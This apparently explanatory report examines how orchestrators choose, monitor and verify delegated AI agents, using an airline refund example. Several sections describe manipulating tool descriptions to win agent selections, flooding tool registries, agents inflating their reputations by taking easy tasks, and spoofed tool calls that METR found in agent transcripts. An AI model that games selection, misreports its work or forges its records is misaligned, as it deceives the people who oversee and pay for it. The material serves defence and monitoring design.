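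Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning tasks by bidding in open markets of AI agents, because they doubt that central registries will scale. Delegators would advertise tasks on a market hub, agents or people would bid, and the delegator would check the bidders' skills against digital certificates. The contract would pair each performance requirement with a way to verify it. If a delegate defaulted and the task cost more at a second auction, the delegate might have to pay the difference, which would discourage bidders from overpromising. Nobody has tested this design as a whole.

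The cheapest bid is often not the fastest or the most reliable. Tomašev and colleagues would rule out any bid that another bid beats on one criterion and at least matches on all the others. Suppose one vendor offers to process a refund for $1 within an hour, another for $2 within a minute, and a third for $2 within an hour. The third is ruled out, and the choice between the other two depends on how much the airline cares about speed. The delegator would repeat the comparison as work proceeds and account for the overhead of switching, since otherwise a task could be passed back and forth between two barely qualified delegates.

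With learned routing, a program predicts from past cases which function will do best on a new one. It might learn that the script handles ordinary refunds well but that refunds to gift cards should go to the agent. Some language models contain a similar router, which sends each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A router's choices depend on the results it learns from, so if the airline records every claim of completion as a success, its router will favour whichever function claims completion most often. The router also learns nothing about functions it never picks, so it has to try them occasionally.

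### A skill matrix in practice

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes an orchestrator that combines several of these methods. In the example of planning a trip to San Francisco, the orchestrator turns the user's request into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta for less than $400. The user can edit these goals before work starts. The orchestrator then compares each task's requirements with a skill matrix, which records every sub-agent's tools, input and output formats, and past performance.

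Suppose three sub-agents can search for flights. One has no tool for buying tickets, and another returns prices in a format the next step can't read. The orchestrator assigns the flight to the third, even if one of the others has a better record at searching. Past performance matters only when more than one candidate remains, although the paper gives no rule for weighing it against the other entries.

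The matching is deterministic, so the same requirements and matrix always produce the same assignment. This makes it possible to explain afterwards why a sub-agent got the task. The interface hides assignments by default, but users can inspect and change them. Zhou leaves the evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the matrix leads to better choices. Its record of past performance would also be of little use unless someone had checked the earlier results.

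### How well models pick tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 tasks involving 220 real tools. Each task gives the model 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible distractors, and usually takes three to six calls. The request doesn't name the tools. Another model grades the final answer against a list of facts it should contain, and a score of at least 75% counts as a pass. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks.

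Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page recorded Fable 5.1 in second place on the leaderboard on 26 October 2026. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, lists it at 87.2%, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, a gap within the margin of error. Part of the rise comes from changes to the test in April 2026, when Scale AI replaced the judge and allowed more tool calls, and the score of Claude Opus 4.5 went up to 69.8%. Smaller models, which a company might prefer for routine work because they cost less, do much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 passing 40.2%.

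These scores measure whole tasks, and a model can pick the right tool and still fail. Scale AI's analysis of failed tasks, averaged across models, found that the model called no tool in 36% of them and called the right tool with wrong or missing inputs in 14.2%. Picking the wrong tool isn't among the four most common failure patterns, the least common of which accounts for 8.5% of failures. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) scores the choice of tools separately from the inputs. An agent that called the refund function with the wrong card number would get full marks there for its choice of tool but not for its inputs.

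If only one tool can do the job, current models usually choose it. Li and colleagues gave five models from 2026 a choice between two email tools, only one of which could copy in a second recipient. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second in the list. But when that tool also called its main address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, even though the user had explicitly asked for a copy.

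### When the description decides

Often several tools can do the job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested what decides which one a model uses. They took requests that a single tool could answer and added a copy of the tool, identical except for its description. They ran each pair in both orders because order alone has a large effect. When the two descriptions were also the same, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

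One added sentence, which called the tool the "most effective function for this purpose" and said that it should be called whenever possible, was enough to change the result. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Combining several edits, including a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. Among ten models, the added sentence had the largest effect on o4-mini, which was built for step-by-step reasoning.

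Because the two tools in this experiment were copies, neither choice was wrong, and the models handled about the same share of requests correctly. But when tools differ in ways their descriptions don't reveal, a model that picks the one with the most confident description may well pick an unreliable one. Whoever wrote that description then has some of the real authority over the task, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

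Ordinary differences between real tools also affect which one a model chooses. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable services, with 100 requests for each group. It measured bias as the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even, so a model that always picked the same service would score 0.8. The models' scores, which average bias towards particular services and bias towards positions in the list, ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. Exposure in training contributed to the bias. A small model picked one language-detection service 0.6% of the time before further training on text full of references to it, and 12.8% afterwards.

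Blankenstein and colleagues found that tool descriptions influenced the choice more than tool names or the explanations of inputs. Li and colleagues, testing newer models, found that changes to the parameter schema had the largest effects. These results are compatible because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explained the inputs, while Li and colleagues changed the inputs' names and structure. In a choice between two tools, renaming one tool's "to" input "recipient_id" cut that tool's share to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number rather than an email address. Renaming it "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%. A developer could therefore lose most of a tool's users because of a name unrelated to how well the tool works.

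### Defences

Vendors can exploit these preferences. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite a tool's name and description over ten rounds, guided by statistics on how often agents picked each version. With the DeepSeek model, this raised the promoted tool's average share of selections from 20% to 82%. Paraphrasing every description before the agent read it made the choices more even, as did filtering out descriptions that a language model rated as improbable text, but neither defence removed the problem. The filter is a weak defence because the attack is designed to produce plausible advertising.

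Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could do the job and a program pick one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the combined bias score from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the small model kept were capable, though it missed about 11% of the capable ones.

Picking at random is fair to vendors, but a delegator wants the best tool. The airline could keep the filter and choose among the remaining tools by testing them itself. The filter also relies on descriptions, so a tool falsely described as able to issue refunds might get through.

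Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They want agents to see records of how tools have performed, collected by a trusted third party or agreed on by many participants. They did not test this, and other evidence suggests it would only partly help. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attacker who fills a registry with tools whose descriptions cover likely requests, so that legitimate tools never reach the shortlist. Even when the ranking took reputation into account, the attack succeeded 68.8% of the time.

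### Why a less reliable function can be the better choice

Even when success rates are accurate, the choice also depends on whether the delegator can detect failures. Suppose that an undetected failure costs $200. Function A succeeds 98% of the time, but nobody can tell when it has failed. Function B succeeds 92% of the time, but a 50-cent check catches 95% of its failures, and redoing the work after a caught failure costs $5.

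| Expected cost per task | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the function | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Checking the result | not possible | $0.50 |
| Redoing caught failures | none | 0.08 × 0.95 × $5 = $0.38 |
| Undetected failures | 0.02 × $200 = $4.00 | 0.08 × 0.05 × $200 = $0.80 |
| Total | $5.00 | $2.68 |

B fails four times as often as A but costs a little over half as much to use, because only 0.4% of its tasks end in an undetected failure, compared with 2% of A's. To match B, A would have to succeed about 99.2% of the time.

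A would be cheaper if the check caught fewer than about 80% of B's failures. It would also be cheaper if an undetected failure cost less than $55, since B's check and repairs would then cost more than they saved. Without any check, B would cost $17 per task.

A delegator that went by track records would probably choose A, because nobody can detect A's failures and its record would show 100% success. B's record would show failures in 7.6% of tasks, all of them caught and repaired. A function with no recorded failures may be excellent, or its users may have had no way to notice failures, so a record of past outcomes needs to include how someone checked them.

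### Reputation and easy tasks

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public and verifiable history of a delegate's work, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. A delegate with a good reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. In their framework, reputation also affects how much authority a delegate gets. A newcomer might face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while an established agent works with little intervention.

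They warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, suppose that two agents have each handled 1,000 refunds:

| | Routine refunds | Disputed refunds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 931 of 950 (98%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 95.1% |
| Agent Y | 198 of 200 (99%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 83.8% |

Y is better at both kinds of refund, but X has the higher overall score because it took mostly routine ones. An airline that sent its disputed refunds to X because of that score would get half as many right as it would with Y. If a better reputation also brings more work, even honest agents would have a reason to avoid difficult cases.

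Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each issued by another party for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. These would show X's record on disputed refunds if X had accepted any. If it had refused them all, the airline should treat its ability as unknown. Caps on transaction value create a similar gap, because handling a thousand $20 refunds honestly and correctly is little evidence of how an agent would handle a $5,000 one.

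### When to skip the selection

Comparing functions also takes effort, so tasks too minor for contracts and verification don't justify a selection procedure either. Tomašev and colleagues place such tasks below a complexity floor, where the delegator can carry them out directly. If the airline needs to convert a refund into euros to show a customer a rough figure, and any of its currency tools would do, it should use the default one.

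A selection procedure is worthwhile if it costs less than it is likely to save over all the tasks it covers. Choosing B over A saves $2.32 per refund, so holding an auction for every refund would lose money if each auction cost $3. A single $500 trial comparing the two functions would recover its cost after 216 refunds. The airline would have to repeat the trial when a vendor changes its function, because the measured success rates may no longer hold.

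## Orchestrators that propose checks on their own results

An orchestrator chooses delegates and decides what each must achieve. When it splits a customer's cancellation into parts, it can also state, before any work starts, how to test each part, so the airline gets proposed checks along with the plan. Checks written in advance are harder to tailor to whatever the delegate produces. However, the airline then relies on the orchestrator's reading of the request for both the work and the checks.

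### Splitting a task until each part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues call this approach contract-first decomposition. A delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. It stops when every part suits a verification method that the available delegates can support, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a short program that tests one piece of output).

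"Sort out this customer's cancellation" is too vague for any such test. An orchestrator could split it into finding the booking, deciding whether the airline owes a refund, issuing the refund, and writing to the customer. A database query can check whether the booking was found and whether the refund was issued. Deciding whether a refund is owed needs to be split further, into questions that can be answered from the airline's records, such as how long ago the customer booked and whether any of the flights has departed. A program can check that the message to the customer gives the right amount and date, but a person has to judge its tone, however finely the task is split.

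The rule also has a timing problem, because the orchestrator can't write the most important check at the outset. It can't determine how large the refund should be until somebody has read the booking. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by waiting to divide a part of the task until the results that part depends on come back. The system also records whether each finished part resolved its question, and if the budget runs out first, it reports which requirements remain unmet. It correctly answered 89.73% of the difficult web research questions in BrowseComp, 2.45 percentage points more than a team of agents built on the same model.

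An orchestrator can also leave something out when it splits a task. If it omits the extra charge the customer paid for a seat, all four checks may pass while the airline still owes the customer money. The system that Deng and colleagues built therefore tests whether each proposed split covers the whole task.

### Agreeing how to watch the work

Tomašev and colleagues want the two sides to settle the monitoring before work starts as well. Their agreement would fix how often the delegate reports, whether the delegator or an outside party inspects the data, and which private data the inspector may see. They describe five choices, each with a lighter and a more intensive option:

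| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option | Possible choice for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The final result | The steps along the way | The result, plus a count of refund calls |
| Observability | Infer progress from changes in a shared system | Get reports from the delegate | Read the payment ledger |
| Transparency | Inputs and outputs only | Reasoning and internal state too | Inputs and outputs |
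| Privacy | The delegate shows its data | The delegate proves the result without showing the data | Show the data, which the airline already holds |
| Topology | Watch only the immediate delegate | Rely on signed reports about delegates further down | Watch the payments agent |

Reading the ledger takes less effort than collecting progress reports from the agent, and the ledger is better evidence because the agent doesn't write its entries as free text. Inspecting the agent's reasoning also has a limit. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written thoughts do not always match its internal state.

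A monitoring plan also needs to specify what will interrupt the work. Some triggers are external, such as a changed or cancelled request, an outage in a service the delegate needs, or a security alert. Others come from the delegate, which may slow down, exceed its budget, stop responding or produce something that fails a check. Tomašev and colleagues base the response on whether the failed step is reversible. If it is, the orchestrator may automatically give it to another delegate. If it is irreversible and critical, the system should stop at once or call a person. They also warn against calling people too often, because overseers who get constant requests start approving them without looking.

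### A proposal for the refund

Suppose the orchestrator has read the booking and found that the airline owes $686. Before it calls the payments agent, it could send the airline this proposal:

1. Before the agent starts, save a copy of the booking and of its entries in the payment ledger.
2. When the agent reports that it has finished, read the ledger through a separate, read-only account that the agent can't use.
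3. Confirm that the ledger contains a new refund of exactly $686.
4. Confirm that it is the only new refund, and that nothing else in the booking or the ledger differs from the saved copy.
5. On the eighth business day, confirm with the payment processor that the refund has settled. Keep the case open until then.
6. Stop the agent and call a clerk if it attempts a second refund after one has gone through, if the amount is wrong, or if the ledger is unavailable.

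A program run by the airline's accounts department would carry out these steps, so the payments agent never checks itself. If the check relied on the agent's own summary, or on a file the agent can edit, it might only reproduce the agent's claim.

Counting refunds catches accidental duplicates, which are common. If the connection drops after the agent calls the refund function but before the reply arrives, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. A check that only looked for a $686 refund would pass, even though the customer had received $1,372. The agent also shouldn't retry while the ledger is unavailable, because the first refund may have gone through. A retry is safe if the ledger is readable and shows no refund, and the processor has none pending.

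*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with customer records, uses similar checks. Its task contracts can specify which calls the agent must make, how many times, with what inputs and in what order. They can also specify the expected final state, changes that must not occur, and criteria for the agent's reply.

The last check is the easiest to forget, because it is due a week after the agent finishes. A ledger entry on the first day shows only that the airline has sent the instruction.

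### VeriMAP

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built and tested an orchestrator that writes its own checks. Their system, VeriMAP, has four components:

- The planner splits the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. For each subtask it writes instructions, names the inputs and outputs, and attaches verification functions, some in Python and others for a language model acting as judge.
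- The executor carries out one subtask, using tools where it needs them. It gets the planner's instructions and the results of earlier subtasks.
- The verifier runs the verification functions on the executor's output. If even one fails, the subtask fails, and the verifier returns the error message or the judge's explanation.
- The coordinator runs the subtasks in order and passes results along. By default it allows three attempts at each subtask. If all three fail, it sends a record of the failure to the planner, which writes a new plan, and work starts again from the top. After five rounds without success, the system reports failure.

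In one competition problem, a test attached by VeriMAP's planner caught an error that a generic verifier missed. The task was to decide whether some real number x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The executor solved for a and got a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so it gave both as answers. But the numerator is also zero at x = −2. Substituting −2 into the original equation makes every term cancel, so −2 is a solution for every a. Substituting 2 leaves 16 = 0, which is never true. The generic verifier was given only the fraction and accepted both answers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this step along with a Python test, which rejected −2. The executor corrected its answer on the next attempt.

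Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose verifier was a language model that received the subtask's instructions but no special checks. They also tested the planner's model working alone with the same tools. In both multi-agent systems, the small model GPT-4o mini did the subtasks.

| Test and planner | One agent alone | Generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-4.1 | 36.49% | 28.38% | 40.54% |
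| Olympiads, GPT-4.1 | 40.80% | 29.00% | 41.20% |
| Olympiads, o3 | 58.60% | 56.90% | 68.40% |
| MultiHopRAG, GPT-4.1 | 68.40% | 77.60% | 78.20% |
| MultiHopRAG, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.40% | 79.00% | 64.60% |

BigCodeBench-Hard contains difficult programming tasks, Olympiads contains competition mathematics problems, and MultiHopRAG contains questions that require facts from several news articles. With GPT-4.1 as planner, VeriMAP beat the generic verifier by about 12 points on each of the first two. Its lead over a single agent was smaller on both. On Olympiads, GPT-4.1 alone came within 0.4 points of VeriMAP, and it generally cost less to run. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which has only 74 test tasks, VeriMAP solved three more than the single agent.

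Much of the benefit came from replanning after a check failed. When Xu and colleagues allowed only one plan, VeriMAP's score fell to 31.08% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 32.00% on Olympiads. The system with the generic verifier gained nothing from replanning on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because its verifier almost never rejected a program.

On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP with Claude Sonnet 4 as planner scored 14 points lower than the generic verifier and 20 points lower than Claude working alone. With o3 as planner, it scored 10 points lower than the generic verifier. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a kind of task, writing a good plan may be harder for it than doing the task. The type of check may also matter. The planner wrote mostly Python tests for programming tasks, but nearly all its checks for MultiHopRAG were instructions to a judge.

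### What a pass was worth

An airline that uses such a system sees only whether the result passed. Xu and colleagues also recorded how often the verdict was wrong:

| Test | Wrong but passed: generic | Wrong but passed: VeriMAP | Right but failed: generic | Right but failed: VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 18.80% | 21.24% | 14.20% | 4.81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.51% | 2.14% | 0.68% | 18.57% |
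| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.62% | 22.97% | 0.00% | 21.62% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.80% | 6.40% | 1.80% | 0.40% |
| Olympiads | 65.40% | 55.40% | 1.40% | 1.00% |

These appear to be shares of all tasks. The generic verifier's 71.62% on BigCodeBench-Hard and its system's accuracy of 28.38% add up to exactly 100%, which would mean it passed every wrong program. The generic verifier's HumanEval numbers don't fit this reading, so anything calculated from the table is approximate.

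On that reading, VeriMAP passed 31 of the 74 programs in BigCodeBench-Hard, and 17 of those were wrong. On Olympiads, about 58% of the answers it passed were wrong, compared with about 59% of all its answers, so a pass gave the user almost no information. On HumanEval, fewer than 3% of the programs it passed were wrong, but it also failed many correct ones.

Retrying until a check passes helps explain why results on hard tasks are so poor. Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that attempts are independent. If the executor is right 60% of the time, then within three attempts the system accepts a right answer in 84% of cases and a wrong one in 12%. If the executor is right only 10% of the time, the system accepts a right answer in 21% of cases and a wrong one in 41%. Each retry gives the executor another chance to be right, but also to make an error the check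 can't detect. A pass on the third attempt is therefore less trustworthy than a pass on a task the executor usually gets right.

Requiring every check to pass has the opposite drawback of rejecting more correct results. If each of a subtask's 14 checks independently rejects 2% of correct results, about 25% of correct results will fail at least one check. This could account for some of the correct programs that VeriMAP rejected.

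### Later tests, on tasks that change something

VeriMAP's tests involved answering questions and writing code, so restarting from the beginning did no harm. An orchestrator that did the same after a failed refund check might pay the customer twice. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related design to agents that operate desktop software. A planner sets a subgoal and its requirements, an actor attempts the subgoal, and a verifier must find evidence that it was met before the system records it as done. In one run, the actor appeared to have exported an image from a document. The verifier found no such file, so the subgoal stayed open until a later search of the disk found one.

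The design helped weaker models most. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%, but that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 only from 75.2% to 78.9%. Another framework, Agent S3, raised the same Qwen model to 60.2%, so much of Qwen's gain may come from having any framework to organise the work rather than from this kind of verification.

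Wu and colleagues compared the verifier's final verdicts with those of the benchmark's own checker on 354 runs. The verifier recognised 81% of the completed tasks, while one that saw only screenshots recognised 67%. Its reported scores imply that more than a quarter of the tasks it accepted as complete were not. Looking for files and command outputs mainly helped it recognise completed tasks and did little to stop it accepting incomplete ones.

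Wu and colleagues attributed 33% of 83 failed runs to the actor and 30% each to the planner and the verifier. A recurring fault was that a later action undid something the verifier had already approved. An orchestrator should therefore repeat the important checks at the end, even if each part passed earlier.

Checks on separate parts can also miss problems between agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that VeriMAP's functions test each agent's output but not whether the agents are working from the same version of shared data. For example, a payments agent might read the fare just before a booking agent changes it, then refund exactly the amount it read, which is now out of date.

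### When the plan and the check share an error

The main objection to letting an orchestrator write its own checks is that it may misunderstand the request. Suppose the $686 paid for two tickets at $343 each, and the customer writes, "My mother can't travel any more. Please cancel and refund us." She means only her mother's ticket, but the planner thinks she means both. It tells the payments agent to refund $686 and writes a check that looks for $686. The agent does as instructed, and the refund would pass every step in the proposal above, including the separate account and the wait for settlement.

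VeriMAP is vulnerable to this because its executors don't normally see the original request, and its verifier applies the planner's criteria. If the planner has misinterpreted the customer's request, no other component is well placed to detect the error.

The size of the problem depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose the executor gets 10% of tasks wrong, and the check is mistaken in 10% of cases in a way that would let a wrong result through. If these errors are independent, both occur in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they always occur together, both occur in 10%, and the check catches nothing. In between, the chance is

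0.01 + 0.09 × r,

where r is the correlation between the two errors, from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Out of 1,000 refunds, the airline would miss 10 errors if the check were independent, 55 at a correlation of 0.5, and 100 if the errors were fully shared. Improving the executor and the check separately won't do much about a misreading that affects both.

Self-written checks should still catch errors that the planner doesn't share, such as a payments agent never calling the refund function or entering $668 by mistake. The airline has to worry about this sort of false success. The checks give much less protection against a misunderstood request.

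### Keeping the author of the check away from the solution

One response is to have different agents write the solution and the check. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this when turning written laboratory procedures into tasks for simulated robots. One agent converts the procedure into a list of steps and objects. A second writes the program that moves the robot. A third, which never sees the program, writes the conditions for success at each step, such as where a beaker should be.

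This keeps the third agent from writing conditions that simply describe what the program does. But the third agent reads the same list of steps as the second. If the first agent wrote "flask" where the procedure said "beaker", the robot would move the flask and the conditions would confirm that the flask had moved. A fourth agent offers some protection by comparing images of the simulated run with the original procedure. For the airline, this would mean giving whoever writes or reviews the check the customer's original message, not just the planner's summary.

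Qin and colleagues audited 100 tasks built this way. Fifty-eight passed all the system's tests the first time, and automatic repairs fixed another 23. People corrected the remaining 19, taking an average of one or two minutes each. The effort involved was encouragingly low, but the audit doesn't show how much the separation helps, because Qin and colleagues didn't compare it with a single agent writing both parts. It also provides little evidence about shared misreadings that passed every test.

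It also matters when the checks are written. When VeriMAP replans, its planner writes new checks after seeing the failure, so it could drop the requirement that the work failed to meet. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluator that prevents this. In a first pass, a model lists the requirements without scoring anything. The system then freezes the list and stores its digital fingerprint, and a second pass judges the agent's work against the frozen list. An orchestrator could also be allowed to change its plan but need the airline's permission to change a check.

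### Approving the checks instead of the work

People can also review the checks. This makes sense for refunds because the same checks apply to thousands of cases. If a clerk costing $40 an hour spends three hours reviewing checks that the airline uses for 10,000 refunds, the review costs 1.2 cents per refund. For a one-time task, reading a dozen short test programs may take longer than looking at the result.

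*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated airline. A language model turned the airline's written policy into formal rules, and the researchers then went through the policy clause by clause, correcting rules and adding missing ones. This took a few hours and produced 24 rules, which they reused for all 50 airline tasks. One rule requires an agent to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. If a plan has the agent look up the booking, see that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it without confirming this, a program that checks proofs rejects the plan before the agent has done anything.

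Approving the plan wasn't enough, because agents don't always follow their plans. With GPT-5.4 mini, checking plans in advance reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10. Violations disappeared when He and colleagues added a monitor that tests each call just before it runs and blocks it if it would break a rule. For irreversible actions, this is clearly better than VeriMAP's approach, which tests the output after the work is done.

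A score of zero violations can't reveal a wrongly written rule, because the same rules decide both what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation. He and colleagues found wrongly written and missing rules while auditing their results, even though people had already reviewed the rules. The benchmark's own measure of completed tasks is better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 64% for the same model without any monitor and 70% for the best rival method. On a different set of tasks involving files and documents, the system completed 18.6%, while the unmonitored model completed 30.2%, though often by breaking the rules.

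Plans also become hard to verify formally as they get longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the limit of current formally verified systems at plans of 5 to 30 actions, which would cover a refund but not a long project.

Reviewers need to see the check itself. Zhou's trip-planning orchestrator converts the user's goals into conditions that a program can test. A user who agrees to "a ticket under $400" may never learn whether the condition includes taxes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on reviewing software designs, uses a stricter procedure in which models draft the criteria, researchers make the final decision on each one, and nobody involved sees the agents' answers until the criteria are fixed.

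*TraceGrant* (2026) compares machine-written contracts with human annotators' versions, and separates departures that are too strict from those that are too permissive. Reviewers should spend most of their time looking for checks that are too permissive, because these cause no trouble until money goes missing, whereas overly strict checks soon draw complaints by blocking proper refunds.

### Testing the tests

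The airline can also test the checks on results it already knows to be right or wrong. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model trained for office work, requires two kinds of evidence before a practice task enters the collection. The first is evidence that the task can be completed, which rules out checks that nothing could pass. The second is evidence that the grader can distinguish correct work from doing nothing and from other worthless shortcuts, which rules out checks that pass everything.

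Programmers often plant errors on purpose and count how many their tests detect, a method called mutation testing. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) uses two collections of such errors to assess a checker for scripts written by language models. It also reports a run of 106 scripts that the checker had accepted. Nine failed, six of them because they left out a call the task required.

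For the refund, the airline could set up a copy of its payment system and create one correct refund and several bad ones: no refund, $668 instead of $686, two refunds, and a refund together with an unwanted change to another flight. The proposal above should detect all of these, but it would pass a $686 refund to the wrong card because it checks the amount, the number of refunds, other changes and settlement, but not which card receives the money. Testing this case would reveal the gap, and comparing the card with the one on the original booking would close it.

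Planted errors work best against omissions like this one. They help less with the mother's ticket, because whoever prepares the test cases may misread the message as the planner did and label the $686 refund correct. Old complaints are a better source of test cases for misreadings, since the customer has already explained what the request meant.

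## What logs, receipts and attestations prove

In the refund proposal, the airline reads the payment ledger directly. Delegators can't always do that. The ledger may belong to another company, or the task may leave nothing to inspect, as when an agent reports that it searched a customer's emails and found no complaint. The delegator then has to rely on records made during the work. How much those records prove depends largely on who could have written or changed them.

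| Record | Who could falsify it | Added cost | Did the function run? | Did it give the stated result? | Was that wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | The agent | Almost none | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |
| Runtime log | Whoever runs the agent, or an agent that can write to the log | Storage | Yes | Shows the tool's reply | No |
| Signed receipt | Whoever holds the signing key | Milliseconds | Yes | Shows the tool's reply | No |
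| Attestation | The delegate that signs it | One more check | Only if the signer looked | Only if the signer looked | Only if the signer knew what the principal wanted |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, unless the cryptography or its code is faulty | Seconds to minutes of computing | Yes, for the program it covers | Yes, for that program's output | No |

### The agent's account and the runtime's log

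An agent's closing message is the easiest record to obtain, but it is the weakest evidence of what the agent did. Asking the agent to explain itself only produces more text from the same source.

The runtime, the program that runs the agent, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns their replies, so it can log every call as it happens. If the log covers every route to the payment system and contains no refund call, the agent didn't issue a refund, even if it reported issuing one.

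A log is only as trustworthy as whoever can edit it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, notes that commercial monitoring products collect their records from inside the agent's process or from its operator's systems, so a fault in the agent can corrupt the record and the operator can rewrite it. An airline running its own agent has little reason to deceive itself, but a vendor that earns $10 per closed case has a reason to deceive the airline. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found spoofed tool calls in some agent transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), so a record the agent can write to is weak evidence.

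Some AI companies sign parts of the record. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its own systems can later confirm that Claude produced it, and Google also signs its models' requests to call tools. Amazon's Bedrock platform logs activity but doesn't sign individual calls. A signature on a refund request, for example, shows that the model made the request, but not that the refund tool ran.

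### Who signs the receipt

A receipt covers the call itself. Its signature is a code computed from the record with a secret key. If anyone changes a signed part of the record, the code no longer matches.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. The model never sees the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and a few facts taken from the output, such as a sender or a price. It also contains fingerprints of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data does. But the same key is used to sign and check receipts, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. The receipts therefore protect an airline from its own agent's mistakes, but not from a dishonest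 vendor that runs the agent.

The design also seems to have a gap. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out that number and the extracted facts. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change a $68 refund to $686 in the facts, and the signature would still match. Signing every field would fix this.

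Figuera would instead have the service that the agent calls sign a receipt. For the refund, the payment processor would sign one with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Even a vendor that controlled the agent and all its records could not produce the processor's signature without the processor's help. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

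The main obstacle is that services have to take part, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the design. Receipts can also be missing, either because an agent acts through a service that issues none or because whoever runs the public log returns only ten of twenty matching receipts. For completion claims, the airline can refuse to close a case until it has the processor's receipt. But it wouldn't know that a receipt was missing for an action nobody reported, such as an unwanted second refund.

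### Comparing a reply with its receipts

Having receipts doesn't help unless something compares them with what the agent wrote. Basu's system does this in six stages:

1. A user makes a request, such as finding a customer's emails about a refund.
2. The runtime runs the search and creates a receipt, which records that the search returned three emails.
3. The runtime gives the model the emails and the receipt's identifier, and instructs it to label every factual claim in its reply.
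4. The model writes the reply and the labels. Each label gives the basis for a claim and cites a receipt. The basis may be a tool's output, an inference, a comparison, an outside source or an empty search result, or the model may have no evidence at all.
5. A verification program checks the signature on each cited receipt and compares the receipt with the claim. "You have three emails" must match the recorded number, and "I found no emails" requires a recorded zero. For an inference such as "the customer seems angry", the program only confirms that the emails behind it exist.
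6. The user sees the reply with a trust level attached, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu adapted the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge. The labels are useful because the system can mark a reasonable guess as a guess and pass it on, without having to accept or reject it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 each contained an error Basu had inserted. The system detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies, and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the text, caught 68% of the errors with 10% false alarms. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% and took several seconds.

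| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
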